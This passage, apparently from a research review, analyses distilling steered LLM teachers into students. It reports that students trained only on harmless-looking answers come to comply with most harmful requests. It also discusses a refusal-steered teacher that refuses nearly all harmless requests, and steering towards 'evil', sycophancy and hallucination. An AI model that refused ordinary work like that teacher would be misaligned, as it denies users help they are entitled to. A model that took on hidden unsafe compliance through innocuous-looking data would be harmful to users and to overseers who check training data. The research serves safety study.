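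Two experiments would help decide between these explanations. If safety training causes the threshold, steering Llama-2 towards something harmless, such as pirate speech, should remove it. If the signal only needs more training data to build up, training on many more answers from the weakly steered teachers should lower the threshold. Measuring the probability that a student starts its answer with a refusal would also help because, as in Feng's experiment, probabilities can shift before sampled answers do.

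For now, safety training is a plausible contributor, but the S-shaped curve would produce much of the same pattern without it.

### Spread beyond the training prompts

The students trained on harmless prompts and were tested on harmful ones, so the transfer ratio measures how far the steering effect spread to unfamiliar situations. This matters for off-target behaviour because a developer could read every training answer, find nothing objectionable, and still end up with a student that complies with most harmful requests.

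The same design may understate transfer in ordinary persona distillation. A teacher steered towards unsafe behaviour has few chances to show it when asked for a recipe, so its answers contain few examples for the student to copy. Makwana's training answers, by contrast, were full of the trait. A ratio of 0.61 is therefore a poor forecast for a cheerful or pirate persona trained on conversations full of that trait. To measure the difference, a researcher could train one student on prompts that bring out the trait and another on prompts that rarely do, with the same teacher and number of answers, and give both the same test.

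### Weak points in the measurements

König and colleagues did not include a teacher steered with a random vector. Their control student removes the effect of distillation, but it can't show whether the chosen direction mattered or whether any vector of the same size would have had the same effect. *The Rogue Scalpel* reports that steering in a random direction can raise the rate of harmful compliance from 0% to between 1% and 13%. An increase of that size could account for a weakly steered teacher's whole effect, but hardly for a rise from 4% to 92%. The same control should be run on the students, because Blank and colleagues found that students learn random vectors too.

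Relying on one judge does less harm to the ratio than it might seem. Suppose the judge labels a share t of truly unsafe answers as unsafe, and wrongly does the same to a share f of safe ones. If the true rate of unsafe answers is r, the measured rate is

f + (t − f)r

Subtracting the control removes f, and dividing by the teacher's change cancels (t − f). The ratio is therefore correct even with a mediocre judge, as long as the judge makes the same errors on all four models.

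That condition may not hold. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four specialised safety judges with 6,642 human labels and found that their accuracy depended on which model had written the answer. GPT-4.1 was not among those judges, and the test included only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which makes mistakes more likely. Still, a strongly steered teacher may write so oddly that a judge misclassifies more of its answers than of its student's. If the judge caught 90% of the student's unsafe answers but only 80% of the teacher's, the ratio would be about an eighth too high.

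Borderline answers are a problem for any judge that has only two labels. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026), two people labelled 240 answers and classed 108 as ambiguous or only partly compliant. GPT-4o agreed with the human label on 103 of the 132 clear answers (78%). It would probably do better on typical answers, because the sample deliberately included many on which automatic judges disagreed. König and colleagues' prompt required GPT-4.1 to label every answer "safe" or "unsafe". If partial compliance is more common in students than in teachers, forcing a two-way choice could affect the ratio considerably.

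The 100 test requests are enough to establish the main Qwen2.5 result but too few for fine comparisons. A measured rate of 60% has a 95% interval of roughly 50% to 69%, and an interval for the ratio has to combine the uncertainty in all four rates. If the teacher's rate changed by 90 points, ratios of 0.25 and 0.32 differ by only about six student answers. Adding test requests would not capture differences between training runs. Morgulis and Hewitt found that the same trait could transfer strongly with one random seed and weakly or not at all with another.

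At one setting, 19% of the teacher's outputs were degenerate. König and colleagues used a separate GPT-4.1 prompt to check for gibberish, repeated phrases and broken syntax. Such outputs make the teacher's score hard to interpret because a garbled answer is neither a refusal nor real help with a harmful request. If a teacher gave 70 unsafe answers out of 100 and 19 garbled ones that were all labelled safe, its unsafe rate would be 70% over all answers but 86% over the readable ones. If the unsteered rate were zero and the student gained 30 points, the ratio of the student's gain to the teacher's would be 0.43 using all answers and 0.35 using only readable ones. The lower ratio measures how much of the teacher's readable behaviour the student picked up, while the higher one overstates the match by counting garbled answers as safe.

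## Steered teachers that a student should copy only in part

The garbled answers in König and colleagues' experiment show that a steered teacher can have faults as well as its intended behaviour, and a perfect student would copy both. Two projects from 2026 used teachers too faulty to deploy. One teacher got only a quarter of its mathematics answers right when it wrote them itself, and the other refused nearly every harmless request. Both produced useful students because the students copied them only in part.

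### A vector from the model's own attempts

In *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation*, Lu, Chaudhury and colleagues (2026) tried to improve models at mathematics without a stronger model to learn from. Each model wrote four solutions to each of 512 problems, and they built a steering vector by comparing its successful solutions with the rest. A solution counted as successful if it reached the right answer within a token budget. The budget was 8,192 tokens for DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, an open model that writes out long reasoning before it answers, and 4,096 for the other four models. Correct solutions that exceeded the budget were grouped with the incorrect ones.

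The vector is a difference of averages, as in the persona recipe, but each activation is first scaled to length 1:

d = (mean of h/‖h‖ over successful attempts) − (mean of h/‖h‖ over the rest), then scaled to length 1

The teacher is the original model with this vector added, scaled to the current activation as in Vitenko's method:

h′ = h + α‖h‖d

Steering starts at the last position of the prompt, so it also affects the first word of the response.

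For the DeepSeek model, 914 attempts were successful. Of the other 1,134, 913 were correct but too long, and only 221 did not reach the right answer. The vector therefore mostly separates short correct solutions from long correct ones. When Lu and colleagues built it from those two groups alone, the student still improved throughout training, though its best score was lower than with the full vector. When they built it from the 221 failures and 221 correct solutions of similar length, the student improved at first and then fell below the original model. The smaller number of attempts probably doesn't explain this, since a vector built in the usual way from only 64 attempts produced a good student. Much of the vector's benefit seems to come from getting the student to finish sooner.

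Three other students learned from teachers steered with a random vector, the original vector with its numbers shuffled, or the exact opposite of the original. The layer, strength and training data stayed the same. All three students got worse as training continued, so the improvement with the original vector depends on its particular direction and not just on disturbing the teacher.

To choose the layer and strength, they took attempts from the second group on 256 new problems and cut each one off after 25%, 50% or 75% of its length. The model then continued from the cut, with or without steering, for up to 12,288 tokens. Without steering, 26.6% of the continuations reached the right answer, compared with 66.0% when steering at layer 18 with α = 0.3. Choosing from 78 settings can favor a lucky result, but each setting was tested on 512 continuations, so luck could account for only a few points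 of the difference.

### Scoring text the student wrote

Here the student writes the training text, without steering, whereas Makwana's teacher wrote it. The steered teacher only scores the text, by giving its own probabilities for each next token. The updated student then writes new responses, and this repeats for 200 updates of 32 responses each. Training responses stop at 4,096 tokens, but test responses can run to 38,912.

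With this method, the original model can serve as the control student, because an unsteered teacher would start out identical to its student and training would change nothing apart from rounding errors.

The loss is a modified KL divergence. For teacher probabilities P and student probabilities Q, each token's contribution has a ceiling τ, which Lu and colleagues set at 0.06:

L = Σ_v min(P(v) log [P(v)/Q(v)], τ)

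Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026) introduced this clipping in *Self-Distilled Reasoner*, where the teacher is the same model with a worked solution in its prompt. They found that stylistic words such as "wait" and "maybe" contributed much more to the loss than mathematical words, and clipping limits the influence of those stylistic words. Clipping is therefore a questionable choice for a persona, because style is often what the student is supposed to learn.

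Clipping can also push a student away from its teacher. In the earlier example, the teacher gives two tokens 90% and 10%, and the student gives each 50%. The contributions are 0.53 and −0.16, which add up to the true divergence of 0.37. The ceiling cuts the first contribution to 0.06, so the total becomes −0.10. A perfect copy would score 0, so the poor copy has the lower loss. Lowering the first token's probability further doesn't increase its contribution, which is already at the ceiling, while raising the second token's probability reduces the loss. Training therefore pushes the probability of the teacher's most likely token towards zero. This happens only when the student starts far enough from the teacher, which in this example means giving the first token less than 84%.

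Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) prove the general result in *When Clipping Reverses Correction*. They also trained four pairs of Qwen3-4B students to copy teachers that could see a worked solution. The students in each pair differed only in whether clipping was used. The clipped students' training responses ended in endless repetition 25 to 450 times as often as the unclipped students' did. Late in training, the clipped students gave tokens that would break off a repetition only 41% to 70% as much probability as their teachers did, while the unclipped students gave them about as much as their teachers did. Each student was trained only once, but the difference went the same way in all four pairs. Leaving out clipping is probably better for anyone who wants a faithful persona.

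### The same teacher in free generation

Lu and colleagues also let the steered models write whole solutions themselves, steered at the same layer and strength as in teaching. The table gives the average percentage of correct answers on four sets of competition problems, with 12 answers per problem. The recovered fractions are calculated from their scores, with the original model as the control.

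| Model | α | Original | Steered, free generation | Student | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 0.30 | 67.6 | 25.6 | 71.9 | −0.10 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.30 | 40.4 | 13.8 | 44.0 | −0.14 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 0.10 | 64.1 | 62.2 | 66.3 | −1.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.05 | 63.3 | 62.1 | 68.0 | −3.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.05 | 62.3 | 62.4 | 65.3 | 30 |

The recovered fraction is useless here. For the first model, steering lowered the teacher's score by 42.0 points and the student gained 4.3, so the fraction is 4.3 / −42.0, or about −0.10. That value could suggest that the student learned almost nothing, even though it improved. For Qwen3-4B, the fraction is 3.0 / 0.1, and the denominator amounts to one or two answers out of 1,440.

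Using the fraction means treating the steered model's own score as the student's target, which is wrong for this method. The steered model is useful here for the probabilities it assigns to text it didn't write, and a model can assign these well even if it writes badly.

### Why the student outperforms its teacher

One possible explanation is that steering errors compound. Suppose steering adds a 1 in 10,000 chance, at each token, of a mistake that ruins the solution. Over a 10,000-token solution, the steered model has a 63% chance of making at least one such mistake. When the same model scores a student's text, steering adds only a tiny amount to the probability of the mistaken token. The next token still comes from the student, so the teacher never continues from its own mistake.

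The test with interrupted attempts complicates this explanation, because the steered model wrote up to 12,288 tokens of its own there and still did much better than without steering. It had less left to write, and the token limit favours a vector that makes solutions shorter. But the result also suggests that the vector helps the model finish a long attempt and hurts when it acts from the start, as a push towards wrapping up would.

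*Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) describes a test that could separate these possibilities. It cuts student responses at points from 10% to 90% of their length and measures how often a teacher completes them correctly. If a steered teacher's errors compound, its success should fall gradually as it has to write more of the response. If the vector mainly harms the start of the response, success should drop sharply only when steering begins near the start. Reading the failed solutions would also show whether the model answers too early or repeats itself for 30,000 tokens, which are different problems.

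A second possible explanation, that the student learns a weaker version of the steering, is not convincing on its own for the two Qwen3 models. König and colleagues' students behaved roughly like teachers steered at 0.4 to 0.7 of the original strength. If a little of this vector improves reasoning and a lot ruins it, a student could benefit from copying a teacher that was steered too strongly. But weak steering should then also help in free generation, and it didn't for these models. At α = 0.05, steering changed their scores by −1.2 and +0.1 points, both within sampling error, while their students gained 4.7 and 3.0 points. Even weaker steering might have helped.

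The DeepSeek model also gives some evidence against the weak-dose explanation. Lu and colleagues trained another student on a teacher steered at 0.75. If the student had absorbed 0.4 to 0.7 of that steering, its effective strength would have been 0.30 to 0.53, and the steered model had already fallen to 25.6% at 0.30. This student scored at least 68.7%, but that was its best result during training and may come from an early point when it had changed little. Having the steered DeepSeek model write at several strengths below 0.3 would test the explanation directly. If it reached about 72% at one of them, a weak dose would be enough to explain that student.

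Clipping may also have protected the students, because the clipped loss stops pulling a student towards the steered teacher where the two disagree strongly. The student would then learn the teacher's small corrections but not its largest ones, which may be the harmful ones. If the same student trained without clipping copied the teacher more closely but did worse at maths, that would support this explanation.

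These explanations can all be partly true. The evidence is strongest that scoring text and writing it are different tasks for a steered model, and weakest on why they differ. A persona teacher's probabilities on student text and its behaviour in conversation therefore need separate tests.

### The best of several checkpoints

The students' scores are probably somewhat too high. Lu and colleagues saved a copy of each student (a checkpoint) every 25 training updates, and they say they chose among these checkpoints as Zhao and colleagues did. Zhao and colleagues report both the last checkpoint's scores and the best score on each benchmark from any checkpoint. For Qwen3-4B, the original model averaged 61.2% on three benchmarks, the last checkpoint 61.4%, and the separate best scores 63.6%. Those best scores came from three different checkpoints, and the best single checkpoint averaged 62.8%.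 *B-OPSD* (2026), a later variant of the method, also averages separate best scores in its main results.

Suppose eight checkpoints of the DeepSeek model were all exactly as good as the original. By a rough calculation, the best of their four-benchmark averages would exceed the true average by up to about 1.7 points through sampling luck alone. Choosing the best checkpoint separately for each benchmark could inflate the average by up to about 3.4 points. The actual effect would be smaller, because some problems are almost always solved and others almost never. The steered model had no checkpoints to choose from, so its score lacked this advantage.

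Selection doesn't account for the DeepSeek student's whole 4.3-point gain. Its curve stayed above the original model's score during the first 100 updates, and students with five different limits on training length all improved. The smaller gains of 2.2 points for OLMo and 3.0 for Qwen3-4B are less certain. The 46-point gap between the DeepSeek student and its steered teacher is far too large for selection to explain.

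Reporting only the best checkpoint can also hide a decline. In *Diagnosing On-Policy Self-Distillation for Reasoning Language Models*, Li, Xue and colleagues (2026) trained students on teachers that could see worked solutions. Accuracy generally fell as training continued towards 300 steps, and answers became longer. The same may not happen with steered teachers, but choosing the stopping point in advance would remove the need to select a best checkpoint.

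### A safety teacher that refuses everything

In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) tried to make a model refuse harmful requests without making it worse at other tasks. They computed a refusal vector by comparing activations on 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions, then added it at one layer for every token. The steered teacher refuses almost all harmful requests, but it also refuses harmless ones. When asked who Larry Page is, the steered Llama-3.2-3B replied that it couldn't give guidance on illegal activities such as hacking.

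The method tries to copy the refusals and leave the rest. It first looks for words that belong to refusing. The steered teacher answers the harmless instructions, which yields a large supply of refusals. At each of the first few tokens, the method compares the steered and unsteered probabilities of every possible token v:

Δ(v) = log [P_steered(v) / P_unsteered(v)]

The 200 tokens with the largest increases each get one vote. After all the responses, the 50 tokens with the most votes form the list S. Looking at five to seven tokens of each refusal, instead of only the first, finds reasons such as "illegal" and "unethical" as well as openings such as "Sorry".

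The results depend heavily on which model writes the responses. When the unsteered Llama-3-8B wrote them instead, the list filled with line breaks. The student trained on that list inserted meaningless paragraph breaks and complied with 75% of the harmful requests in JailbreakBench, up from 1%.

For training, the student writes eight responses to each of 100 harmful requests, and the loss is a reverse KL divergence that counts only the listed tokens:

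L = Σ_{v in S} Q(v) log [Q(v)/P(v)]

An exact match with the teacher would minimize this loss if the sum covered the whole vocabulary, but it covers only part. Setting the derivative of Q log(Q/P) to zero gives Q = P/e, so the loss is smallest when the student gives each listed token about 37% of the teacher's probability. If the teacher gives "Sorry" 60%, that token adds 0 to the loss when the student also gives it 60%, and −0.22 when the student gives it 22%. A partial copy therefore minimizes the loss as published, even for the words it is meant to transfer. Training with this loss would also change a student whose teacher was not steered, so such a student would be an informative control, but Li, An and colleagues report none.

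Li, An and colleagues measured refusal of both harmful and harmless requests. In the table, "harmful" is the average percentage of harmful requests that succeeded across seven test sets. "Harmless refused" is the percentage of 805 ordinary instructions that the model refused, as detected by a search for typical refusal phrases.

| Model | Harmful: original | Harmful: teacher | Harmful: student | Harmless refused: original | Harmless refused: teacher | Harmless refused: student |
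|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87 | 0.07 | 0.91 | 2.24 | 96.27 | 3.98 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59 | 0.00 | 1.48 | 1.37 | 94.91 | 2.73 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26 | 0.00 | 4.06 | 2.11 | 100.00 | 2.24 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3.75 | 0.00 | 3.54 | 1.61 | 99.88 | 1.24 |

The recovered fraction works well here if it is calculated separately for each behaviour. With the original model in place of the missing control, the two Qwen students recovered 0.70 and 0.68 of the teacher's extra safety but only 0.02 and 0.01 of its refusals of harmless requests, which is close to the method's aim. The Llama students recovered 0.23 and 0.06 of the safety and practically none of the refusals of harmless requests. Llama-3-8B copied hardly anything, possibly because its learning rate was a tenth of the one used for the Qwen models, so its low rate of refusing harmless requests is poor evidence of selective copying.

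The models mostly kept their general ability. When they always chose the most likely token, their average score over five benchmarks changed by between −0.75 and +0.27 points. With ordinary random sampling, however, Llama-3.2-3B's average fell from 60.1 to 55.6, and its score on a set of mathematics problems fell from 35.4 to 23.8. A developer who tested this student only without random sampling would have missed most of the decline.

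It is less clear that the word list kept the student helpful. When the loss covered the whole vocabulary, scores on mathematics and coding were lower in all four models, by 0.4 to 3.9 points in the tests without random sampling. Those students still solved most of the problems that the *SafeSteer* students did, so they can't have copied the teacher's habit of refusing everything. The training requests were all harmful, so the student never saw the teacher refuse a harmless one. That may have done more to keep the student helpful than the choice of 50 words. Measuring how often the students trained on the whole vocabulary refuse harmless requests would settle the question.

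The student's activations also support the claim that it changed little on ordinary prompts. Li, An and colleagues ran 300 general prompts through the original model, the teacher and the student, and projected the final layer's activations onto two dimensions. The teacher's points formed a separate cluster, while the student's lay almost exactly on the original model's. This is a coarse test, because the teacher's shift is so large that it probably determines the two dimensions, and the plot would not show a smaller shift in another direction.

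### Stating which differences are wanted

In both projects, the students were better than their teachers because they copied the teachers only in part. A report on such a student therefore has to state which of the teacher's changes the student was meant to copy.

Before training, a developer can list which of the steered model's changes the student should copy. Without that list, it is too easy to call every improvement intended and every loss a side effect. For a cheerful assistant that should keep its skill at mathematics, the target for the recovered fraction is 1 for the trait score and 0 for mathematics. Neither target makes sense for a method like that of Lu and colleagues, where the student is supposed to do better than both the original and the steered model, so the report should give the scores of all three models.

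The training method can also select what to copy during training. *When to Follow the Teacher* (2026) observes that many of a teacher's suggestions on text the student wrote are destructive. It weights each suggestion by whether taking it, and then letting the student finish, would make success more likely. This requires a measure of success, which is available for mathematics but not for most personas. A judge's trait score could serve, but a student trained that way might learn to exaggerate the trait.

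A student can also improve by learning something nobody meant to teach it. Li, Xue and colleagues trained Qwen3 students with their long reasoning mode off to copy teachers that had it on and could see worked solutions. When tested with the mode on, the students averaged 56.2%, compared with 53.5% for the original models. Students whose teachers could not see the solutions still reached 55.4%, so most of the gain came from the difference in mode rather than from the solutions.

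Safety tests of the steered teacher alone would have been misleading about these students. On SORRY-Bench, the hardest of the seven safety tests for Qwen2.5-7B, the steered teacher complied with none of the harmful requests, while its student complied with 7.3% of them.

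## Personas trained into weights compared with activation steering

Several groups have given a model the same trait in two ways, once by changing its weights and once by steering its activations. None of the models with changed weights was trained to copy a steered model, so the results are only indirect evidence about distilled personas. In the comparison where the two models came closest to expressing the trait equally strongly, one lost far more of its mathematical ability than the other, although it isn't clear that the choice between weights and activations was the cause.

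### Subtracting one fine-tuned model from another

Fierro and Roger (2025), in *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic*, look for a direction in a model's weights that corresponds to a trait. The model answers simple questions under a system prompt that asks for the trait, and again under one that asks for its opposite. They then remove the prompts and train two copies of the model with LoRA, one on each set of answers. If the original weights are θ₀ and the two trained copies have weights θ₊ and θ₋, the direction is

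w = (θ₊ − θ₀) − (θ₋ − θ₀) = θ₊ − θ₋

A model with the trait has the weights θ₀ + kw, where k sets the strength. A negative k suppresses the trait.

The subtraction removes what the two copies learned in common. Suppose training on the trait answers raises one weight by 5, 3 because the answers are short and 2 because of the trait. Training on the opposite answers, which are also short, changes the same weight by 3 − 2 = 1. The difference of 4 comes entirely from the trait. This works cleanly only if the effects are additive, and Fierro and Roger's intuition is that they roughly are, because fine-tuning changes the weights so little.

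A persona vector comes from the same kind of subtraction, applied to activations instead of weights. Fierro and Roger compared persona vectors with weight arithmetic on prompts unlike the training questions, and the persona vectors were weaker. On tests of sycophancy, weight arithmetic was better at changing the content of an answer and not just its tone. Persona vectors for "evil" carried over less well to multiple-choice questions about ethical decisions. When the model reasoned before choosing, steering with persona vectors also produced more answers that contradicted the reasoning.

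In another test, they trained a model never to refuse mathematics problems, then tried to restore its refusals using only a narrow set of blatantly harmful questions. They tested it on harmful requests phrased as school mathematics. Weight arithmetic restored refusals, but steering with a vector derived from the same harmful questions did not. Refusals mixed into the training data also generalised surprisingly far.

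A judge who rates only open-ended answers could miss such differences. For example, a steered teacher and its student might sound equally sycophantic in conversation, while only the student gives in when it has to choose an answer. But persona vectors may be a weak baseline for weight arithmetic. In one reader's informal follow-up to the work, weight arithmetic scored above a carefully written prompt but below eight methods that act on activations. Fierro and Roger also used only narrow multiple-choice tests to check for side effects.

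### Equal trait scores, unequal side effects

In *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026) ran a broader comparison on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They followed the standard persona-vector recipe and drew on the same filtered answers for every method. The persona vector acts at one layer. The "fine-tuned" model learned from the trait answers alone, while weight arithmetic used both the trait answers and the contrasting ones. Their own method, the "direct edit", turns persona vectors into weight changes without training. For each method with adjustable settings, they chose the setting with the highest trait score that kept coherence at 70 or above.

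Each cell gives the trait score, then the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

| Model and trait | Original | Persona vector | Direct edit | Weight arithmetic | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 0.0 / 77.1 | 14.1 / 75.8 | 63.3 / 76.4 | 90.7 / 74.5 | 95.6 / 60.0 |
| Llama, hallucination | 17.0 / 77.1 | 61.5 / 73.1 | 98.6 / 73.4 | 99.1 / 36.1 | 94.5 / 76.4 |
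| Llama, sycophancy | 3.6 / 77.1 | 63.9 / 75.4 | 94.6 / 74.5 | 87.1 / 77.4 | 89.6 / 76.0 |
| Qwen, evil | 0.0 / 78.5 | 8.6 / 78.3 | 62.0 / 79.5 | 65.6 / 76.7 | 74.5 / 74.3 |
| Qwen, hallucination | 11.5 / 78.5 | 89.0 / 71.6 | 99.8 / 74.2 | 100.0 / 63.8 | 74.0 / 79.5 |
| Qwen, sycophancy | 4.4 / 78.5 | 90.5 / 75.7 | 89.8 / 77.5 | 91.0 / 63.8 | 60.1 / 78.2 |

Weight arithmetic produced a stronger trait than the persona vector in all six cases, though the difference was very small for sycophancy in Qwen. The persona vectors probably scored low for evil partly because of the coherence limit, since Perin and colleagues also tried stronger steering but did not select it.

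In most rows, the trait scores are too far apart to show whether methods that induce a trait equally strongly also have equal side effects. The exception is sycophancy in Qwen, where the persona vector, the direct edit and weight arithmetic all scored between 89.8 and 91.0, but the model's mathematics score fell by 2.8, 1.1 and 14.7 points respectively. MMLU scores for the three were within 0.3 points of one another and of the original model's, so they didn't reflect this difference, much as MMLU didn't reflect the change in safety that Tang and colleagues found.

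The loss from weight arithmetic may come more from the multiplier, k, than from changing the weights. Perin and colleagues trained the two copies for at most 100 steps, then multiplied the difference between them by 10 to reach that sycophancy score. They used multipliers of 14 and 18 for the other traits in Qwen, and 4 to 6 in Llama. Multiplying a small change by 10 makes it less safe to assume that its effects add up. A distilled student may avoid this problem because its weights normally aren't scaled after training. The fine-tuned model, for which they list no multiplier, kept nearly all of its mathematical ability, but its sycophancy score reached only 60.1.

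Perin and colleagues also tested trait suppression by reversing each method's sign while system prompts requested the trait. In Llama, weight arithmetic cut the hallucination score from 97.5 to 3.3, while the persona vector cut it only to 79.1. But weight arithmetic also lowered the mathematics score from 77.1% to 0.3%. MMLU fell only from 68.3 to 64.2, so the model probably hadn't lost the ability to do arithmetic. It may have stopped giving definite answers, or started writing them in a form the scoring program couldn't read.

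Editing against one trait also lowered others. The direct edit against hallucination in Qwen lowered prompted sycophancy from 64.7 to 6.6 and prompted evil from 69.9 to almost zero. The edit against evil in Llama was more selective. It lowered evil to 0.5 and left hallucination at 93.8, although sycophancy fell from 92.1 to 71.3. Perin and colleagues give no matching figures for single persona vectors, so it is unknown whether steering would have affected other traits in the same way.

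### Training data, weights and method

Perin and colleagues used the same filtered answers for fine-tuning and steering, so different source text can't explain the gap in Qwen's mathematics performance. If the data had differed, badly written answers could have made the fine-tuned model less coherent, and a steering vector computed from better text would have seemed less damaging only because of the text.

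The results also count against blaming low mathematics scores on weight changes in general, since how a method changes the weights evidently matters a great deal. The direct edit and weight arithmetic both change weights, and for hallucination in Llama they reached almost the same trait score (98.6 and 99.1). But the direct edit scored 73.4% on mathematics and weight arithmetic scored 36.1%. Weight arithmetic altered every linear layer, the token embeddings and the output layer, while the direct edit altered only the attention output matrices in a range of layers.

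The direct edit starts from a singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple parts:

W = Σ σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ

Each part measures how much of the direction vᵢ is in the input, multiplies that by σᵢ, and writes the result along uᵢ. Let s be the persona vector scaled to length 1, μ the average input to W, and α the strength of the edit. The new matrix is

W′ = W + αsqᵀ, where q = Σ sign(μᵀvᵢ)σᵢvᵢ

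The edit responds to the same input directions as W, but its output always lies along s. The signs ensure that the average input, μ, moves the model towards the trait. Suppose W has rows (2, 0) and (0, 3), and μ is (1, −2). Then q is (2, −3). For an input equal to μ, qᵀz is 8, so the edit adds 8αs. For the input (1, 1), qᵀz is −1, so the edit adds −αs, which pushes the model slightly away from the trait. Like a rank-one LoRA, the edit adds a fixed direction scaled by an amount that depends on the input.

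Perin and colleagues also compared the direct edit with steering at the same layer of Llama, over a range of strengths. They steered either the output of the whole block or only the output of attention, where the edit acts. The edit kept more of the model's MMLU score for a given trait score, and they conclude that the advantage comes from encoding the intervention in the weights. That conclusion doesn't follow, because a hook at the attention output could calculate αs(qᵀz) and add it, giving the same outputs as the edit. The test is better evidence that steering that varies with the input does less damage than constant steering.

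LoRA training also changes activations in ways that vary with the input, so a persona student might reach its teacher's trait score with less damage than steering causes in the teacher.

### Turning a weight change into a vector

Kunda and colleagues worked in the other direction, from LoRA weights to steering vectors. Write h(x, s) for a layer's activations on prompt x when the LoRA runs at strength s, so that s = 0 is the original model and s = 1 the fine-tuned one. Their approximation is

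h(x, s) ≈ h(x, 0) + s · ∂h/∂s, with the derivative taken at s = 0

The steering vector is this derivative averaged over many prompts.

A small example shows how the approximation and the averaging can each cause errors. Suppose two successive layers each multiply their input by 2, and a LoRA scaled by s raises both multipliers to 2 + s. An input of 1 then gives (2 + s)² = 4 + 4s + s². The fine-tuned model has s = 1, so its output is 9. The derivative at s = 0 is 4, so the approximation gives 4 + 4 = 8. Averaging causes a separate error. For inputs of 1 and 3, the derivatives are 4 and 12, but a constant vector adds their average, 8, to both outputs.

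The steered Mistral and Gemma models showed the requested styles less than half as often as the LoRA models, even with vectors at every layer. Using more layers did not always help. In Mistral, a vector at one layer produced the styles 40.7% of the time, compared with 32.6% for vectors at every layer.

Kunda and colleagues also computed ordinary contrast vectors, which include persona vectors, from the same synthetic conversations used to train the LoRAs. At a single layer, these produced the requested styles 27.4% of the time on average, compared with 42.6% for the vectors derived from LoRAs. Both sets of vectors act on activations, so here too the method made a large difference without a switch between weights and activations. Better tuning might close part of the gap, because Kunda and colleagues took the settings for the contrast vectors from earlier work.

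They measured output styles such as bullet points, not character traits, and did not test whether mathematical or other abilities were preserved. Their results show how much of a fine-tuned behaviour a vector can reproduce, but not whether it also reproduces the side effects.

### Which behaviours steering can produce

The result of comparing two methods may also depend on the trait. Bas and Novak (2025) tested 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B in *What Can We Actually Steer?* (also circulated as *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*). They steered the model at layer 15 and compared its trait scores with those it got from a simple prompt telling it what to be.

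| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misaligned behaviour, such as deception | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters, such as a pirate or a vegan | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Steering for writing style worked with double spacing, but with capital letters it often did worse than a prompt. Bas and Novak suggest that a vector can strengthen a disposition the model already has but can't supply the knowledge that a role requires. The scores for public figures fit this explanation well. The evidence from stock characters is less clear, since Blank and colleagues found a vector that made Qwen talk like a pirate, and steering at another layer might have worked better in Llama too.

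Steering also produced much worse responses than prompting. Average relevance to the question was 44.0 under steering and around 80 with prompts, and average coherence was 49.3 against about 88. These averages include every steering strength Bas and Novak tried, from 1 to 20, so they probably exaggerate the damage at a sensible strength. Still, a student distilled from a steered Marie Curie may be learning to copy a poor impersonation, in which case a recovered fraction near 1 would mean only that the student is equally poor.

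Bas and Novak name fine-tuning as a third method but report no scores for it. Banayeeanzade, Tak and colleagues (2025) provide some of the missing evidence in *Psychological Steering in LLMs*, where they used all three methods to give Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct emotions such as joy and anger. They measured how often a judge recognised the intended emotion in the model's writing, and how often the model chose that emotion when asked in a multiple-choice question how it felt. The judge also rated the text from 1 to 5.

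| Method | Source of examples | Emotion in writing | Emotion chosen | Fluency | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt with examples | Personal accounts | 87.3% | 100% | 4.6 | 4.3 |
| Steering at two middle layers | Labelled online comments | 74.6% | 98.6% | 4.3 | 3.8 |
| Steering at all layers | Rewritten sentences | 72.7% | 1.7% | 4.5 | 4.0 |
| Fine-tuning | Rewritten sentences | 73.5% | 46.7% | 4.8 | 4.3 |

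Steering at two layers and fine-tuning were equally good at putting emotion into writing, but the steered model chose the right emotion twice as often. The training data may explain some of this gap. The fine-tuned model learned from everyday sentences rewritten in an emotional tone, and when the steering vector came from those sentences too, the steered model almost never chose the right emotion. That version also steered at every layer instead of two, so the data may not be the only reason it did worse. Unlike the work of Perin and colleagues, this comparison can't separate the effect of the data from that of the method.

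The pattern was different for personality. Models fine-tuned to be extraverted did well on a multiple-choice questionnaire, but less well when they had to respond to situations or when a classifier assessed their writing style. Steering at a few layers matched or beat the best prompt on both these tests. The training data may matter here as well, since the examples were short statements expressing a trait, much like questionnaire items.

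Banayeeanzade and colleagues also looked for effects on safety. Steering towards joy made the model easier to talk into harmful answers and less likely to refuse. A prompt asking for joy also weakened its safety, so this effect may come partly from the trait rather than the method. Other effects appeared with only one method. Fine-tuning for neuroticism made the model less resistant to attempts to get round its safety training, and steering towards agreeableness made it agree with more stereotypes. Because the methods were not compared at equal trait scores, these findings are useful mainly as a list of what to test.

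### How an unsafe persona spreads

One side effect is that the trait can appear where nobody wanted it. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, fine-tuned five models on dangerous advice about either medicine or extreme sports. They then counted unsafe answers on that subject and on others, such as cooking and home repairs.

They found a simple relation between the two rates after a probit transformation, which converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve. A rate of 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1, and 16% becomes about −1. If z is the transformed rate, then

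z on the new subject ≈ a + b × z on the training subject

The slope b measures how quickly unsafe behaviour on the new subject rises with unsafe behaviour on the training subject. When training could change every layer, the line explained 97% of the variation across models and training settings for training on medicine and testing on home repairs. Longer training or a different learning rate mostly moved a model along the line. In Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, replacing full fine-tuning with LoRA changed the slopes by at most 0.13.

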